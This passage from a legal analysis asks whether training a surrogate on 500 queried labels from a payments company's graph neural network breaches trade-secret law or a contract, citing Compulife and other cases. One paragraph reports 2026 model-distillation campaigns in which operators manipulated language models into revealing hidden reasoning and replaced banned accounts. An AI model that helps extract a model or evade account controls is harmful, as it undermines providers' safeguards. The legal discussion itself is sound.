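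In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama set that ruling aside. It reasoned that taking enough public quotes must at some point amount to taking the database, and that taking a substantial portion of the database is sufficient. It added that collecting quotes by hand was unlikely ever to be improper, but that it might be improper to use a bot to collect more than a person practicably could. The competitors lost the second trial, and in 2024 the appeals court upheld awards of $184,225.87 in compensation and $368,451.74 in punitive damages.

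The payments company could argue that the rival took its model piece by piece in the same way. There are several weaknesses in that argument:

- **Volume.** Compulife's competitors took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes. The rival made 500 submissions, which is fewer than 17 a day over a month, and a person could upload that many by hand. The company also sells access through a programming interface, so it expects customers to automate their queries.
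- **What each answer contains.** The quotes came out of the secret database, whereas a label contains no weights or records. The company would have to persuade the court that the behaviour itself is the secret. If it succeeded, it might not need to say exactly what share the rival took. Brasher accepted that nobody knew the share in Compulife's case, because falling revenue and lost customers showed that the competitors had taken enough to be a threat.
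- **Deception.** Brasher relied partly on the fact that the competitors had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their collection work, and called this deceptive. One of them had also lied in an email to get access to the software. A rival that uses its own name and the documented graph format does nothing comparable. If it opened the account under a false name, the company could allege misrepresentation.

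The largest gap is reverse engineering. Compulife's competitors never claimed to have reverse-engineered anything, so the court left the question open in 2020. A GNN copier would surely raise it. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* quotes a 1996 Senate statement that replicating a secret after lawful access "should be fine" if it violates no copyright, patent or other part of the act. The manual adds that it is no defence that someone could have reverse-engineered the secret. The copier would need to show that it did so, and its query records would then help the company prove a breach of contract.

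The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. According to the directive's preamble, a contract can prohibit this. It is uncertain whether a model on the provider's server counts as such a product, since customers can use it but never hold a copy. American law is less clear about the effect of a contract. Section 1839 mentions breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but a promise not to train a competing model is not a promise to keep a secret.

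Hiring someone else to send the queries would not protect the rival. Brasher upheld the full award against all four of Compulife's competitors, including one who mainly lent his name and insurance licence.

### Contract terms

The company's best claim is probably for breach of contract. Its terms of service could forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. A rival that accepted those terms and then trained a surrogate would break them, even though it invented every graph it submitted. The company doesn't have to prove that anything was original, new or secret.

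Courts have enforced contracts that restrict the use of material other laws don't protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court upheld a licence that restricted commercial use of telephone listings, while assuming that copyright did not cover them. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice allowed contractual limits on a database that neither copyright nor the database right protected. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another American appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode a website's terms against copying its song lyrics. The payments company would have to argue that a ban on training competing models goes beyond a ban on copying.

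A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a bank buys the surrogate from the rival, the company can't sue the bank for breaching terms it never accepted. The company can sue the bank under trade-secret law, but only if the bank knew or had reason to know that the surrogate was produced by improper means.

Disputes over language models in 2026 show how owners enforce their terms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30) describes operators who manipulated its models into revealing hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption or compromising a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that it gave no hard evidence. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report,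 says OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week and wants Congress to legislate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes tracing similar campaigns through IP addresses and shared payment methods, though Just Security reports that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, US security agencies called distillation itself legitimate but objected to account misuse and evasion of controls. Bans would protect the owner of a GNN less, because an attacker who needs only 500 submissions could finish before anyone noticed.

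### The case for allowing it

There is a good argument that the rival did nothing wrong, at least if the terms didn't forbid it. *Reverse Engineering* (2017), from an American Bar Association handbook, calls reverse engineering "uniformly accepted", even when it produces a duplicate or a superior product. All state trade-secret laws permit it, according to the handbook, and the Supreme Court has described it as an essential part of innovation. On this view, the rival bought answers from the company, and learning from them is ordinary competition.

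Patent law gives another reason for trade-secret law to allow people to learn a function from a product's behaviour. An inventor who wants a patent on a function has to disclose it and accept that the exclusive rights will expire. If trade-secret law prohibited learning the function this way, owners could get much the same exclusivity without meeting either condition.

McCarthy criticizes the 2020 Compulife ruling in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, calling it the first federal appeals decision in more than half a decade to expand liability for web scrapers. He contrasts it with two rulings that narrowed their liability, though those concerned the federal anti-hacking statute and don't directly contradict it. Brasher acknowledged that scraping may be perfectly legitimate, citing uses such as academic research and journalism. A researcher who copies a GNN to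 study its weaknesses and never sells the copy would also cause little loss for the owner to claim.

The argument is much weaker if the rival promised not to train a competing model. The company would then be enforcing one customer's promise, and everyone else would remain free to build a similar model.

### Connecting the surrogate to the queries

For either a contract or a trade-secret claim, the company has to show that the rival used its model's answers. American courts can dismiss a suit before the plaintiff sees any of the defendant's files. In June 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI without leave to amend, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. Although that case did not involve model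 queries, the payments company would also have to plausibly allege copying.

The model owner's logs would show which account submitted the graphs, and the graphs' random features would look unlike real payments. But if the rival used a shell company, the owner would have to connect that account to the rival. The logs also can't show what the account holder did with the labels. High agreement between the two models doesn't prove copying either, since independently trained models can agree on most cases, and a watermark may not have survived the extraction.

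A court might let the case proceed based on the strange graphs and the timing of the queries and the rival's product launch. The company could then demand the surrogate's training data. If the rival had kept that data, it would contain 500 graphs that match those in the company's logs, along with the company's labels for them.
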